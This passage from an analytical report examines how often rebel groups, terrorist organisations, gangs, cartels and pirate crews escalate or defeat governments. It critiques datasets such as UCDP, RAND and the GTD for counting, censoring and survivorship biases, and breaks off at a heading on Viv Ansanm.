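Some of the fall in victories may come from how UCDP counts endings. If a war dropped below 25 deaths three times before the rebels captured the capital, it would add four endings to the data, and only one would be a rebel victory. The rebels' victory rate would be 25 percent even though they won the war. United Nations University reports that 60 percent of conflicts in the early 2000s relapsed within five years. Toft (2010) notes in *Ending Civil Wars* that rebel victories produce the most durable settlements. A rebel victory is therefore more likely than an inconclusive ending to be the last one recorded for its war. As low-activity endings became more common, the share of endings that were rebel victories would have fallen even if rebels had kept winning as many wars.

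The institute's series and version 3 of the termination data, which Kreutz's codebook describes, both end in 2019. UCDP has since released version 4, which matches its conflict data up to 2024. The termination data will always lag behind events because Kreutz can code an ending only after a quiet year.

### From wars that ended to groups that formed

None of these percentages is the chance that a new armed group will defeat a government. The termination data leave out every group that never reached 25 deaths in a year, which in Malone's sample is four pairs in five. They also leave out wars that are still going on. Rustad (2025), in *Conflict Trends*, counted 61 active state-based conflicts in 36 countries in 2024. An insurgency that has gone on for thirty years without success doesn't lower the rebels' victory rate until the fighting stops.

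The number of groups in each war also affects how often a group wins. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the average conflict now involves almost twice as many pairs of opponents as in the 1950s. If rebels won the same share of conflicts but twice as many groups fought in each, a group's chance of winning would fall by about half, unless the winners shared power.

The two rates can still be roughly combined, because Malone's lower threshold and UCDP's entry rule are both 25 battle deaths in a year. About 20.4 percent of pairs reached that threshold, and rebels won about 10 percent of the wars that ended. Multiplying the two gives 2.0 percent, or 26 victories among 1,274 pairs. The Correlates of War victory rate of 21 percent applies to wars with 1,000 deaths, a level that 6.1 percent of Malone's pairs reached, which gives a second estimate of 1.3 percent, or about 16 victories.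 If half of the pairs that fell short of each threshold are missing from the data, the two estimates fall to 1.1 and 0.7 percent.

The two methods agree fairly well despite using different definitions of victory, which is somewhat reassuring. Both are rough because they apply a victory rate per ending to pairs that may have had several endings, and so several chances for the rebels to win. This makes the estimates too low for persistent groups. Both methods also combine periods that only partly overlap, since the victory rates go back to 1945 and Malone's data to 1970. One or two victories per hundred recorded pairs is a reasonable summary, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

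Even that estimate may be too high for a group starting from nothing. The Institute for Economics & Peace notes that wars that break out in capitals often involve parts of the regular army, with trained troops and heavy weapons from the first day. The National Salvation Front won quickly in Romania after much of the army had changed sides. Such cases count as rebel victories, but they are weak evidence about what a few dozen people with stolen rifles can do. An analyst studying groups that start small should exclude these victories from the numerator and all groups with similar army support from the denominator.

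### The Taliban, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and the wars of 2025

Rebels took two capitals in the first half of the 2020s. The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, and an offensive led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian Islamist group, drove Bashar al-Assad from power in December 2024. Both outcomes meet Kreutz's test for a rebel victory. How much they add to the rebel victory rate depends on the unit being counted.

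The Taliban had already ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, so their 2021 victory adds one to a count of how conflicts ended but not to a count of groups that have ever taken power.

HTS formed in January 2017 through a merger of several Syrian factions. If an analyst treats the merged organisation as a new group, as Kreutz did with the Salvadoran alliance of 1981, HTS went from formation to victory in under eight years. Its founding factions would then count as groups that disappeared, even though many of their members ended up on the winning side. Other rebel forces also took part in the final offensive, so Syria in 2024 had one winning group or several, depending on whether the analyst counts these allies as winners. Wedgwood Young and Florea treat the fragmentation of the rebel side as one of three ways in which victories differ, along with the threat that the defeated regime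 still poses and how far outside powers made the victory possible.

In 2025, armed groups made large gains in three African wars. Early in the year, M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in eastern Congo. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) took El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur, in October. In Mali, the jihadist coalition Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM) attacked fuel convoys and caused severe shortages in the capital, Bamako. After these gains, M23 and the RSF were clearly on the rung for holding territory, and JNIM already controlled parts of the Malian countryside. None of the advances ousted a government, so none was a rebel victory under Kreutz's definition.

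The three groups are also awkward examples of groups that started small. The RSF belonged to the Sudanese state's own forces until it turned on the army in April 2023, so it began its rebellion with tens of thousands of armed men. M23 briefly held Goma in 2012 and lost to the Congolese army and United Nations troops in 2013. A researcher whose data ended in 2014 would have recorded a defeat, but M23 took up arms again in late 2021.

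JNIM shows why it matters whether a dataset counts rebel groups or pairs of a group and a government. Global Issues' *Military Conflicts at Historic High as US Signals Retreat from World Stage* (2025) reports that JNIM operated in five West African countries in 2024. If it were fighting all five governments, a dataset built like Malone's would give it five rows. If it then won only in Mali, its success rate would be one in five by pair and one in one by group.

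These widely discussed cases from 2021 to 2025 affect the long-run rate far less than the choice of dataset does. Starting from about 36 rebel victories in 357 endings, adding the Taliban and HTS raises the share from 10.1 to 10.6 percent. Adding a victory in each of Mali, Sudan and Congo would raise it to 11.3 percent. These calculations leave out the other wars that ended after 2012, most of which had no winner and would lower the rate. It would take about 50 additional rebel victories to reach 21 percent, the rate in the Correlates of War dataset.

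A few cases can change the rate for a single decade much more. Suppose 50 conflicts ended in some decade and rebels won two of them, or 4 percent. If five more conflicts had ended, all in rebel victories, the rate would be 7 of 55, or 13 percent. With so few cases, a tripling like this could be chance, so it would be rash to conclude that rebels had become more likely to win.

Including all five victories in the numerator, with nothing else changed, raises the estimate per pair from 2.0 to 2.4 percent. But Malone's list stops in 2012, so including later winners without the later failures would reintroduce survivorship bias.

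### The rates rung by rung

The last row of this table is a calculation from the rows above it. The others are counts, or shares that scholars have published.

| Rung | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viable | 4 groups | 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda from 1986 | Lewis | One country and very few groups |
| 25 battle deaths in a year | 260 pairs (20.4%) | 1,274 pairs of group and target state, 1970–2012 | Rubin and Malone | Unknown number of missing failures; about 11% if half are missing |
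| 1,000 battle deaths in a year | 78 pairs (6.1%) | The same 1,274 pairs | Rubin and Malone | As above, about 3% if half are missing; late groups had little time to escalate |
| Holds territory | No count | No count | None of the datasets used here | Analysts have to establish control case by case |
| Defeats the government, UCDP | About 36 victories (10%) | 357 civil war endings, 1946–2012 | IDOS for the endings, Wedgwood Young and Florea for the share | One war can end several times; leaves out groups that never reached 25 deaths |
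| Defeats the government, Correlates of War | 21% | Civil wars that ended since 1945 | Wedgwood Young and Florea | Leaves out conflicts below 1,000 deaths |
| Defeats the government, per pair | About 16 to 26 victories (1.3–2.0%) | 1,274 pairs, 1970–2012 | Calculated from the rows above | Multiplies rates that have different units and periods |

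## Measuring how long terrorist groups last and how they end

A named terrorist group can be included in a dataset after a single bombing, so terrorism datasets contain many more groups that failed early than civil war datasets do. Even so, terrorism datasets differ widely in how many groups they show ending within a year.

### How a guess became a standard figure

The common estimate that 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year comes from a 1992 encyclopedia article by the political scientist David Rapoport, published before any global dataset of these groups existed. Phillips (2017), in *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, quotes the original wording, "Perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year." Rapoport added that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year are gone by their tenth.

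Some of the best-known scholars in the field repeated the figure, including Bruce Hoffman in the book *Inside Terrorism* and Audrey Kurth Cronin in the journal *International Security*, though Cronin wrote that it needed updating. Phillips found dozens of other studies that cited it. Some took it from a later work instead of from Rapoport, a few gave no source, and one changed "perhaps as many as" to "well over". A few researchers noticed that their own data contradicted the figure but said so only in a footnote.

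Most of them also missed that Rapoport had narrowed the claim. The 2004 edition of the article applied the 90 percent figure only to left-wing groups, which Rapoport called the third wave of modern terrorism. In the four datasets that record ideology, between 29 and 67 percent of left-wing groups failed in their first year. These rates were well below 90 percent, though they were higher than the rates for ethnic or religious groups in all four datasets, sometimes by only two or three percentage points.

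### Phillips's test on eight datasets

Phillips compared eight global datasets and left out any that required a minimum number of attacks, because that requirement excludes short-lived groups. Four of the eight used records of terrorist incidents from RAND, an American research organisation. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, tried to cover every terrorist group active between 1968 and 2006. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2012), in *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*, refined that list. Phillips had built the third dataset for an earlier study, and Jodi Vittori had built the fourth by coding a random sample of 100 groups.

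*On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations*, by Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer, used ITERATE, a dataset of attacks with an international element, such as a bomb at a foreign consulate. The other three datasets came from the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which also covers domestic attacks. Laura Dugan produced one, Joseph Young and Dugan produced another, and Miller produced the largest for *Patterns of Collective Desistance from Terrorism*.

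| Dataset | Source of incidents | Groups | Lasted a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | RAND | 648 | 25% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | RAND | 586 | 26% |
| Phillips | RAND and GTD | 633 | 28% |
| Vittori | RAND | 100, sampled from 897 | 59% |
| Blomberg and colleagues | ITERATE | 1,414 | 67% |
| Young and Dugan | GTD | 2,223 | 68% |
| Miller | GTD | 2,437 | 71% |
| Dugan | GTD | 2,103 | 74% |

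The average of the eight datasets, 52 percent, which people now quote as the correction to Rapoport, is a poor summary because three datasets give less than 30 percent and five give 59 percent or more. It also gives Vittori's 100 groups the same weight as Miller's 2,437. Weighting each dataset by its number of groups raises the average to 62 percent. The eight measurements are also not independent, because the three GTD lists overlap heavily and Gaibulloev and Sandler built on Jones and Libicki.

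The three lowest rates all come from lists of around 600 groups that used RAND data. Phillips suspects that small lists miss short-lived groups. Without those three rates, the average rises to 68 percent. RAND data alone cannot explain the low rates, because Vittori also used them and found 59 percent.

### Why the lists disagree

The lists differ much more in how many brief groups they include than in how many lasting ones. Of Jones and Libicki's 648 groups, 162 (a quarter) were gone within a year and 486 lasted longer. In Miller's list, about 1,730 were gone within a year and about 707 lasted longer. Miller's list therefore has nearly 1,570 more brief groups and roughly 220 more lasting ones, some of which formed after Jones and Libicki's data stop.

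Some of those 1,570 are real groups that RAND missed. Its database covered only international attacks until 1998, so a group that bombed a few domestic targets in 1975 and then broke up would not appear in it. ITERATE covers only international attacks for its whole period. Jones and Libicki also suspect that a small group is more likely to be recorded if it operates in a rich country with plenty of news media.

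Other names on the longer lists never belonged to separate groups. An organisation may claim an attack under a false name, a lone attacker may invent an organisation, and a coder may mistake one cell for a whole group. The GTD also includes the Medellín and Cali drug cartels, which few people would call terrorist groups.

Aliases can badly distort the first-year failure rate. If one organisation operates for ten years and claims three of its attacks, each under a different invented name, a dataset that accepts every name will contain four groups, three of which appear to have lasted less than a year. The dataset will show a first-year failure rate of 75 percent, when the true rate is zero.

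Gaibulloev and Sandler merged different versions of the same name, such as Lashkar-e-Taiba and Lashkar-e-Toiba. They still found almost the same first-year failure rate for groups as Jones and Libicki, so spelling differences probably have little effect on the rate in lists of this size. Invented names are harder to remove, because a researcher has to find out who was behind the attack.

Splits raise a similar problem. If a coder closes a group's entry when it splits in two and opens an entry for each faction, the dataset counts one campaign as three groups, each with a shorter life than the campaign. A coder who treats the larger faction as the original group will record a longer life for that group and one fewer ending.

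Researchers also date groups differently. Jones and Libicki date a group's start from the first sign that it existed and was committed to violence, and its end from the earliest evidence that it had disbanded or given up terrorism. Blomberg and colleagues have data only on attacks, so they count a group as ended when it stops attacking, even if its members still meet. Some of the many organisations that attacked only once, which they call "one-hit wonders", may have spent years recruiting before the attack or hiding after it.

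Gaibulloev and Sandler object that groups such as the Basque separatist group ETA and Peru's Shining Path sometimes paused for a year or more without disbanding. Earlier studies counted such groups as new when they returned, so one long-lived group was recorded as two or more shorter-lived ones. Miller identifies the same two difficulties in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), where researchers must decide what counts as an organisation and when it has stopped.

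Leaving out short-lived groups cannot explain the whole gap between Vittori's 59 percent and Jones and Libicki's 25 percent. If 59 percent of the 897 groups behind Vittori's sample were gone within a year, about 370 lasted longer. Jones and Libicki count 486 such groups on a shorter list. The margin of error on a sample of 100 is about ten percentage points, which is too small to account for the difference. Omitting short-lived groups would not raise the number of longer-lasting ones, so the two studies must have dated some groups differently or included different groups.

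Terrorist organisations look more durable than they are when a list misses brief groups, and less durable when it counts aliases as separate groups. Probably between 30 and 70 percent of separate organisations fail within their first year. To narrow that range, someone would have to check how many of the roughly 1,700 short-lived names in the GTD were real groups.

### Groups still active when the data stop

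Even a perfect list would contain groups whose lifespans nobody knows yet. Of Jones and Libicki's 648 groups, 244 were still active in 2006, when the data stop. Statisticians call such cases censored. For example, a group that formed in 2004 and was still active in 2006 had lasted two years by then, but could have ended the next month or gone on for decades.

A survival table deals with this by showing, for each year of life, how many of the groups still under observation ended in that year. Here is one for 100 invented groups.

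| Year of life | Active at start | Ended during year | Data stop at end of year | Chance of ending that year | Share surviving to end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 30% |

The last column multiplies the yearly chances of surviving (0.50 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.30). The ten groups whose data stop after one year count only in the first row, so they affect only the survival rate for the year researchers could observe them.

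Simpler methods give wrong answers. If a researcher drops the 36 groups that were still active, 64 remain, and 50 of those ended in their first year, so the first-year failure rate appears to be 78 percent instead of 50. If the researcher counts all 36 as three-year survivors, the three-year survival rate appears to be 36 percent instead of the table's 30, because 20 of the 36 had not yet existed for three years.

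The opposite problem, late entry, occurs when researchers notice a group only after it has survived for a while. Suppose another 60 groups enter the records at the start of their third year, and 12 of them end during that year. A correct table adds these groups only to the third row, where 16 of 80 groups now end, which is still 20 percent.

A researcher who counts the 60 late groups from the day they formed will also put them in the first row. The first-year failure rate then falls from 50 percent to 31 percent (50 of 160), and three-year survival rises from 30 percent to about 50 percent. The mistake is easy to make because the late groups' founding dates may be accurate. But if any of these groups had failed in its first two years, it would never have entered the records.

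RAND's switch in 1998 could have produced this pattern. A group that formed in 1980 and attacked only at home could enter the incident records only if it was still attacking 18 years later. Jones and Libicki would then date it from 1980, as their rules require, but similar groups that broke up in 1981 would be missing. This may partly explain why the three RAND-based lists have such low first-year failure rates.

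Censoring also affects Rapoport's second claim, that nearly half of the groups that survive one year are gone by the tenth. Phillips puts the share at 62 percent in Jones and Libicki's data, 58 percent in his own, 78 percent in Dugan's and 35 percent in Gaibulloev and Sandler's. But Gaibulloev and Sandler themselves give 56 percent. They also report that 68 percent of their 586 groups, or about 398, existed for ten years or less. Only 371 of the 586 had ended by 2007, so at least 20 or so of the 398 were still active. Different treatment of young active groups could explain why Phillips got 35 percent and Gaibulloev and Sandler got 56 percent from the same data.

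The main analysis in the same paper avoids the problem. It divides each group's life into years and estimates the chance that a group active in a given year ends that year. This is the survival table method with explanatory factors added.

By 2006, 62 percent of all the groups that Jones and Libicki studied had ended, but only 32 percent of the religious ones had. The religious groups had had less time to end, because their median starting year was 1997, compared with 1988 for the others. Jones and Libicki therefore compared groups that had formed in the same period, and the religious ones still lasted longer.

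### How 648 groups ended

Jones and Libicki assigned one main cause to the end of each group, even though most groups end for several reasons. They left splintering out of their headline percentages because members of splintered groups went on using terrorism elsewhere. This excluded 136 of the 404 groups that had ended.

| Outcome by 2006 | Groups | Share of the 268 other endings | Share of all 648 |
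|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% | 18% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 17% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 4% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 3% |
| Splintered | 136 | Excluded | 21% |
| Still active | 244 | Excluded | 38% |

The 27 victories make up 10 percent of the 268 endings without splintering, 7 percent of all 404 endings and 4 percent of all groups. The 4 percent is the appropriate starting estimate for a new group, since nobody can know in advance that it will end without splintering. That share could rise if some of the 244 active groups won later, and would fall if the early failures that the list probably omits were added. Dividing the 27 victories by Miller's 2,437 names gives 1.1 percent, though those names include aliases and cover seven more years.

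Jones and Libicki also define "victory" more broadly than Kreutz's data on rebel victories does. They code a victory when a group ends because its goals have been achieved, even if the group didn't achieve them itself. For example, the Armenian Resistance Group wanted an independent Armenia and disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed, though it had done nothing to cause the collapse. Jones and Libicki found that terrorism had little or nothing to do with the outcome in most of the 27 victories. The winners usually had narrow aims, such as changing a policy or controlling a territory, and no group that wanted a social revolution won.

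They treat the African National Congress as an important exception. It turned to terrorism in the 1960s, became a legal party in 1990 and later governed South Africa. The other well-known successes they cite, the Irgun in Palestine, EOKA in Cyprus and the FLN in Algeria, all came before 1968, when the data begin. The share of groups that defeated a government through their own violence must therefore be well below 4 percent.

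The 114 political endings are just as mixed. The FMLN in El Salvador fought a civil war and became a legal party after a peace agreement in 1992. RENAMO in Mozambique signed an agreement the same year and won 112 seats in the 1994 elections. The category also includes a small French group that briefly used terrorism to protest the war in Afghanistan and then went back to nonviolence.

RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), a short brief on the study, describes all the political endings as accommodations with a government, but the full study includes some groups that gave up violence without a formal agreement. An analyst measuring escalation has to separate these cases, because the FMLN had escalated most of the way while the French group had hardly started.

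No religious group in the study had won, and Jones and Libicki concluded that al-Qaeda had almost no chance of overthrowing a government. But the evidence for the general pattern is thin, because only 45 religious groups had ended and 26 of those had splintered, leaving 19 that ended in other ways. If religious groups won as often as the rest, we would expect about two victories among those 19, with roughly a one-in-eight chance of none. Censoring also weakens the evidence, since the Taliban were still fighting when the data ended and took Kabul 15 years later.

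*Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016* (Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2020) extends the record by a decade. It covers 760 groups, takes their attacks from the GTD instead of RAND, and records when each group started, how long it lasted, how large it became and how it ended. The extra years should replace some censored cases with known endings. But 760 is less than a third of the organisations Miller counted in the GTD up to 2013, so most of the short-lived names are still missing, and a low first-year failure rate in this dataset would not settle the dispute.

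### Why the largest groups won more often

Jones and Libicki found that groups with more than 10,000 members won over 25 percent of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 rarely won. Nearly two-thirds of all the groups had fewer than 100 members.

The 25 percent covers groups that had at least 10,000 members at their peak, which may have come years after they formed, so it should not be applied to a new group with big ambitions. To grow that large, a group has to avoid arrest, find money and attract recruits for a long time, and most groups fail before then. Only 30 of the 648 ever became that large. If a quarter of those 30 won, that is seven or eight groups, or little more than 1 percent of the 648.

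Success can also cause growth, because people are more willing to join a group that seems likely to win. Jones and Libicki warn that long-lived groups may be large simply because they had more time to recruit. Their statistical test can't separate the two effects. They gave each group a success score that started with the square root of its age in years. If the group was still active, they doubled this, up to a maximum of 10 points. They added 10 points for a victory, or 2 for a political ending or a split. A group that police broke up after a year scored 1, and one that was still active after 25 years scored 10.

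Peak size explained 32 percent of the variation in these scores, and adding ideology, goals, national income and political freedom raised that only to 34 percent. But groups that last longer score higher and also have more time to grow, so peak size and score would be correlated even if size did not help groups survive.

Gaibulloev and Sandler report that a group with a 10 percent higher peak membership is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points less likely to end in any given year. They too use peak size for every year of a group's life, so a group that reached 5,000 members in its twentieth year is counted as having 5,000 in its first, when it may have had 30. Their advice to act against groups before they grow may well be right, but this estimate is weak support for it.

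A fairer test would record every group's size at the end of its first year and then follow all of them, including those that never grew. Hou and colleagues' newer data also give peak size, so they have the same problem. The 25 percent figure is more useful for a group that already has 10,000 members, although it rests on very few cases. If 8 of 30 such groups had won, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 46 percent.

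## Counting gangs and pirate crews without a complete register

No global dataset covers street gangs, drug cartels or pirate crews, so an analyst has to build the denominator from local counts that police, researchers and journalists made for their own purposes. The escalation rate can vary a hundredfold, depending on which counts the analyst includes and whether they treat a coalition of gangs as one group or many.

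### Gangs in the United States and Medellín

The National Gang Center's *Measuring the Extent of Gang Problems* gives a long series of yearly national estimates for the United States, based on a survey of police and sheriffs. The last estimate, for 2012, is 30,700 gangs and 850,000 members, or about 28 members per gang. According to *Highlights of the 2007 National Youth Gang Survey*, from the US government's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), the sample includes all police departments in cities of at least 50,000 people and all suburban county forces, plus random samples of smaller towns and rural counties.

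The National Gang Center lists the usual criteria for a gang as three or more members, generally aged 12 to 24, with a shared identity, some permanence and an elevated level of crime. Most of these gangs have little in common with a rebel group except that they are organised and sometimes violent.

The total also depends on how many police forces researchers ask. OJJDP's *Number of gangs and gang members* puts estimates from before 1995 at 8,600 to 9,000 gangs. The 1995 survey used a much larger sample that included counties, and the estimate rose to about 23,000. Between 1996 and 2003 the estimated number of gangs fell by 35 percent but the number of members fell by only 16 percent, perhaps because many small gangs disappeared or merged, or because police changed what they called a gang. Security Magazine's *US Gang Members Expand, Evolve and Become More Violent* describes a rival federal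 assessment for 2011 that found about 10 percent more gangs and 79 percent more members than that year's survey.

All these figures are counts of gangs active in a given year. Malone's dataset of armed groups covers four decades, so a fair comparison requires the number of gangs that existed at any time during a period. If the population is steady, the number of new gangs each year equals the number active divided by their average lifetime. With 27,000 active gangs and an average life of five years, 5,400 new ones form each year, and 81,000 exist at some point in a decade. If they last twenty years on average, the total for the decade is 40,500. An analyst who doesn't know how long gangs last could get the denominator wrong by a factor of two even with a perfect yearly count.

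Local research can produce a much better list. In *Gang rule*, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) identified about 350 gangs in Medellín, Colombia, and about 400 in its metropolitan area. They combined newspaper and police information with their own interviews, which included 140 members of 79 criminal groups, roughly half of them in the city's prisons. They also hired the city's main organised crime journalist and a former gang member who worked in outreach.

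These gangs, known as combos, usually have 15 to 40 salaried members and control a few square blocks. Almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood has one, and most residents know where its borders are, so the researchers probably missed few active combos. But the list includes only gangs active today, so it would omit a combo that its neighbours wiped out in 1995. Many of the listed combos have existed for decades and are the survivors of a larger population that nobody counted.

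### Mexico's 37 or 543 criminal groups

The counts for Mexico differ much more. narcomappingmx (2022), a contributor to the crime blog Borderland Beat, compared several of them. The last two figures in this table come from Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation.

| Who counted | When | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico's attorney general | 2019 | 37 |
| CIDE, a Mexican research centre | Published 2022 | More than 150 |
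| Crisis Group, first study | Published 2020 | 197 |
| Crisis Group, groups active at one time | Late 2020 | 205 |
| Crisis Group, all groups over the period | Mid-2009 to 2020 | 543 |

To build its list, Crisis Group downloaded posts from Borderland Beat and similar sites, used software to pick out possible group names, and checked them by hand. An earlier version had 463 groups. Anonymous bloggers can report what newspapers are afraid to print, but they write mostly about groups that kill people or hang up banners, so a quiet extortion ring may never appear on the list.

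Many of the names belong to local cells of a cartel or to pieces of a broken one. After Mexican marines killed a leader of the Beltrán Leyva Organization in 2009, its members turned on each other, and remnants such as Los Rojos and Guerreros Unidos went on fighting for territory. Breaking up one cartel added several groups to the denominator, which lowers the apparent rate of escalation even if the violence gets worse.

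Crisis Group notes that the US Drug Enforcement Administration recognised only nine of the 543 as major trafficking organisations. Those nine are 1.7 percent of the longest list, but would be 24 percent of the attorney general's 37 groups.

Adding up regional counts can overstate the national total, because a group active in several regions may be counted in each. Phillips has published counts of criminal groups in each Mexican state from 2000 to 2018, which suit comparisons between states. But the Jalisco New Generation Cartel is dominant in six states and has a significant presence in another 20, according to Vision of Humanity's *The organised crime landscape in Mexico*, so a national sum could include it 26 times.

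Estimates of the number of gangs in Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince, differ by a factor of four. *Gangs of Haiti* (2022), by the organised crime research network GI-TOC, estimated 200 gangs in the country and about 95 in the capital. Two years later, UN News' *Haiti* reported 150 to 200 armed groups nationally but only about 23 gangs in the metropolitan area. In March 2026, Dickinson's *Haitian gangs expand reach as police are accused of ‘summary executions’* gave at least 26 for the capital and its surroundings. Three-quarters of the capital's gangs are unlikely to have disappeared, because the national figures hardly changed. The lower counts probably treat several neighbourhood crews under one leader as a single gang.

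### Why most criminal groups avoid fighting the state

A gang of 28 people cannot fight an army, but weakness does not explain why larger criminal groups hold back. Vision of Humanity links each of Mexico's six most lethal groups to at least 7,000 deaths in conflict between cartels since 2004. Organisations that can fight on this scale could pass the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths against the government if they wanted to. *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (2017), a chapter in a book on drug wars, points out that almost every trafficking organisation faces some police pressure, yet few attack the state systematically, and that most traffickers keep a low profile, run away or submit peacefully when police catch them.

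Gang leaders in Medellín told Blattman and colleagues that their gangs, called combos, break up fights, punish thieves and settle disputes partly so that nobody has a reason to call the police. A combo makes most of its money by selling drugs at fixed corners. When police come to deal with a fight or a burglary, buyers leave, and the officers may demand a bribe or seize the drugs. A murder is worse for the combo because it brings in specialised units from outside the neighbourhood, whom the gang cannot easily bribe or frighten.

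Blattman and colleagues used a 1987 reorganisation of Medellín's districts to test whether gangs govern only where the state is absent. The reorganisation left some blocks closer to the offices responsible for policing and disputes, and others further away. The city then nearly tripled its police officers per head over the following decades. In a 2019 survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, the researchers found that being 400 metres closer to these offices raised reported gang rule by 23 percent. Some of the evidence suggests that the increase occurred mainly near profitable drug markets. The survey did not support the gang leaders' claim that governing made residents loyal.

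Governments can make fighting more or less attractive to cartels. Lessing (2017) argues in *Bribes and bullets* that cartels fight when repression is not conditional enough, meaning that attacking officials brings a cartel little extra punishment. Suppose a crackdown costs every cartel $10 million a month, and a cartel can save $2 million in bribes by threatening the police. The threats are worth making because the cartel loses the $10 million either way. If the government instead cracks down only on violent cartels, the same threats cost $10 million to save $2 million.

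Mexico's government fought all cartels "without distinctions", while Brazil switched to conditional repression. Lessing (2013) reports in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* that over six years crackdowns drove a ninefold increase in violence between cartels and the state in Mexico and a two-thirds decrease in Brazil. Other things also changed in both countries, so the contrast does not prove that conditionality caused the difference. Still, Mexico's cartels are unlikely to have become nine times as strong in six years. A low rate of open war can reflect a choice that a change in policy can quickly reverse.

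Colombia was Lessing's third case, and cartels fought the state in all three countries. The comparison can therefore show what makes cartels that might fight the state more or less violent, but not how often cartels fight it.

Criminal groups can also gain power over a government without fighting it. Blattman and colleagues describe Bello, a municipality just north of Medellín, as apparently heavily captured by organised crime. GI-TOC calls Haiti's gangs the mercenary partners of politicians and state administrators. In February 2026 Haitian police broke up a network of 17 people that allegedly included five police officers, some of whom had escorted members of the Tokyo gang or supplied them with weapons. A gang that controls a mayor but kills nobody ranks low on the escalation ladder, although it may have more influence than one that shoots at soldiers. Any dataset of criminal groups should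 therefore record captured local governments separately, because counts of battle deaths don't include them.

### Atlantic pirate crews, 1716–1726

Pirates were less likely to stay out of the records, because shipowners complained about robberies and courts tried the crews that the navy caught. In the article *Under the Banner of King Death* (1981), the historian Marcus Rediker used such records to estimate that 4,500 to 5,500 Anglo-American pirates were active between 1716 and 1726. Rediker's book *Villains of All Nations* (2004) puts the number at about 4,000. The average crew had about 80 men, so these totals equal 50 to 69 crews of that size.

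The number of crews is less certain than the number of men, because crews kept splitting and recombining. Rediker traced more than 70 percent of the pirates to two lines of descent. One began with Benjamin Hornigold and other captains in the Bahamas, and the other with a chance meeting between George Lowther and Edward Low in 1722. There may have been far more than 69 crews if every split made a new one, or fewer than 50 if crews lasted by replacing the men they lost.

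Even famous captains rarely lasted three years. Edward Teach, known as Blackbeard, had his own command by 1717 and died fighting a naval party in November 1718. Bartholomew Roberts became captain in 1719, took about 400 vessels and died in battle with a British warship in February 1722. William Fly led a mutiny in May 1726, and the authorities in Boston hanged him that July. Benjamin Hornigold accepted a royal pardon in 1718 and then hunted other pirates. Nobody knows for certain what happened to Edward Low.

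Rediker estimated that the authorities hanged at least 400 pirates in this period, and probably 500 to 600. That is between 7 and 15 percent of all pirates, depending on the estimates used. Many others drowned, died of disease, took pardons or went back to ordinary work, and often no record shows which.

Later readers know mainly the captains described in *A General History of the Pyrates*, published in London in 1724 under the name of Captain Charles Johnson, probably a pseudonym. The first edition had chapters on fewer than twenty captains, one of whom, Henry Avery, was active in the 1690s. Johnson relied heavily on newspapers and printed trial reports, so a captain was more likely to get a chapter if his crew had been tried or he had died in a well-publicised fight.

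Survivorship bias usually leaves failures out of the record, but Johnson's *General History of the Pyrates* tends to leave out crews that succeeded by their own standards. A crew that robbed six ships and went home with the money gave him little to write about. The book therefore makes the typical crew look more destructive than it was, and piracy look more likely to end on the gallows. A second volume in 1728 added Captain Misson, founder of a pirate republic in Madagascar called Libertalia. Historians regard both as fiction. Anyone who took the story as fact would wrongly count a pirate as having founded a state, the highest level of escalation.

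None of the real Atlantic crews overthrew a government, though zero cases among about 60 crews do not prove that the chance was zero. They came closest to holding territory at Nassau in the Bahamas, where pirates used the harbour freely until Governor Woodes Rogers arrived with warships and pardons in 1718, but no single crew controlled Nassau. Teach also needed a flotilla to blockade Charleston in May 1718, and used four vessels with several hundred men.

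### Zheng Yi Sao's confederation

Pirates on the South China coast built a far larger alliance. Dian Murray's *Pirates of the South China Coast, 1790–1810* (1987) traces the alliance's origins to Vietnam, where the Tây Sơn rulers hired Chinese pirates to fight for them in the 1790s. After those rulers fell in 1802, the pirates returned to Chinese waters and fought one another. In 1805 Zheng Yi and other leaders signed a pact that set rules for their fleets. Zheng Yi died two years later, and his widow, Zheng Yi Sao, took command.

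Estimates of the confederation's size at its height range from about 40,000 to 70,000 people. Its fleets, each with its own coloured flag, sold safe passage to merchant ships, collected payments from coastal villages and repeatedly beat the provincial navy. For a few years the pirates had more control than the government over who could sail along much of the Guangdong coast, which puts the confederation on the rung for holding territory. It did not try to overthrow the Qing dynasty.

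The leader of the Black Flag fleet then refused to help the Red Flag fleet in a battle, fought that fleet soon afterwards and surrendered to the government early in 1810. Zheng Yi Sao negotiated her own surrender that April, bringing in 17,318 people and 226 junks.

Chinese crews averaged about 77 people per junk, almost the same as the average Atlantic crew, so crew size does not explain why they got further. The pact that joined them and their years of military service in Vietnam are more likely explanations.

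At 77 people per crew, the Chinese pirate confederation had roughly 500 to 900 crews. Suppose it had 700, and an analyst adds them to 60 Atlantic crews. If each crew counts as a group, 700 of 760 pirate groups came to dominate a coast, or 92 percent. If the whole confederation counts as one group, the figure is 1 of 61, or 1.6 percent. The two figures differ only because the unit changed. Neither is a sensible estimate for pirates in general, because the analyst chose the Chinese case for its fame.

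### Viv Ansanm and escalation by merger

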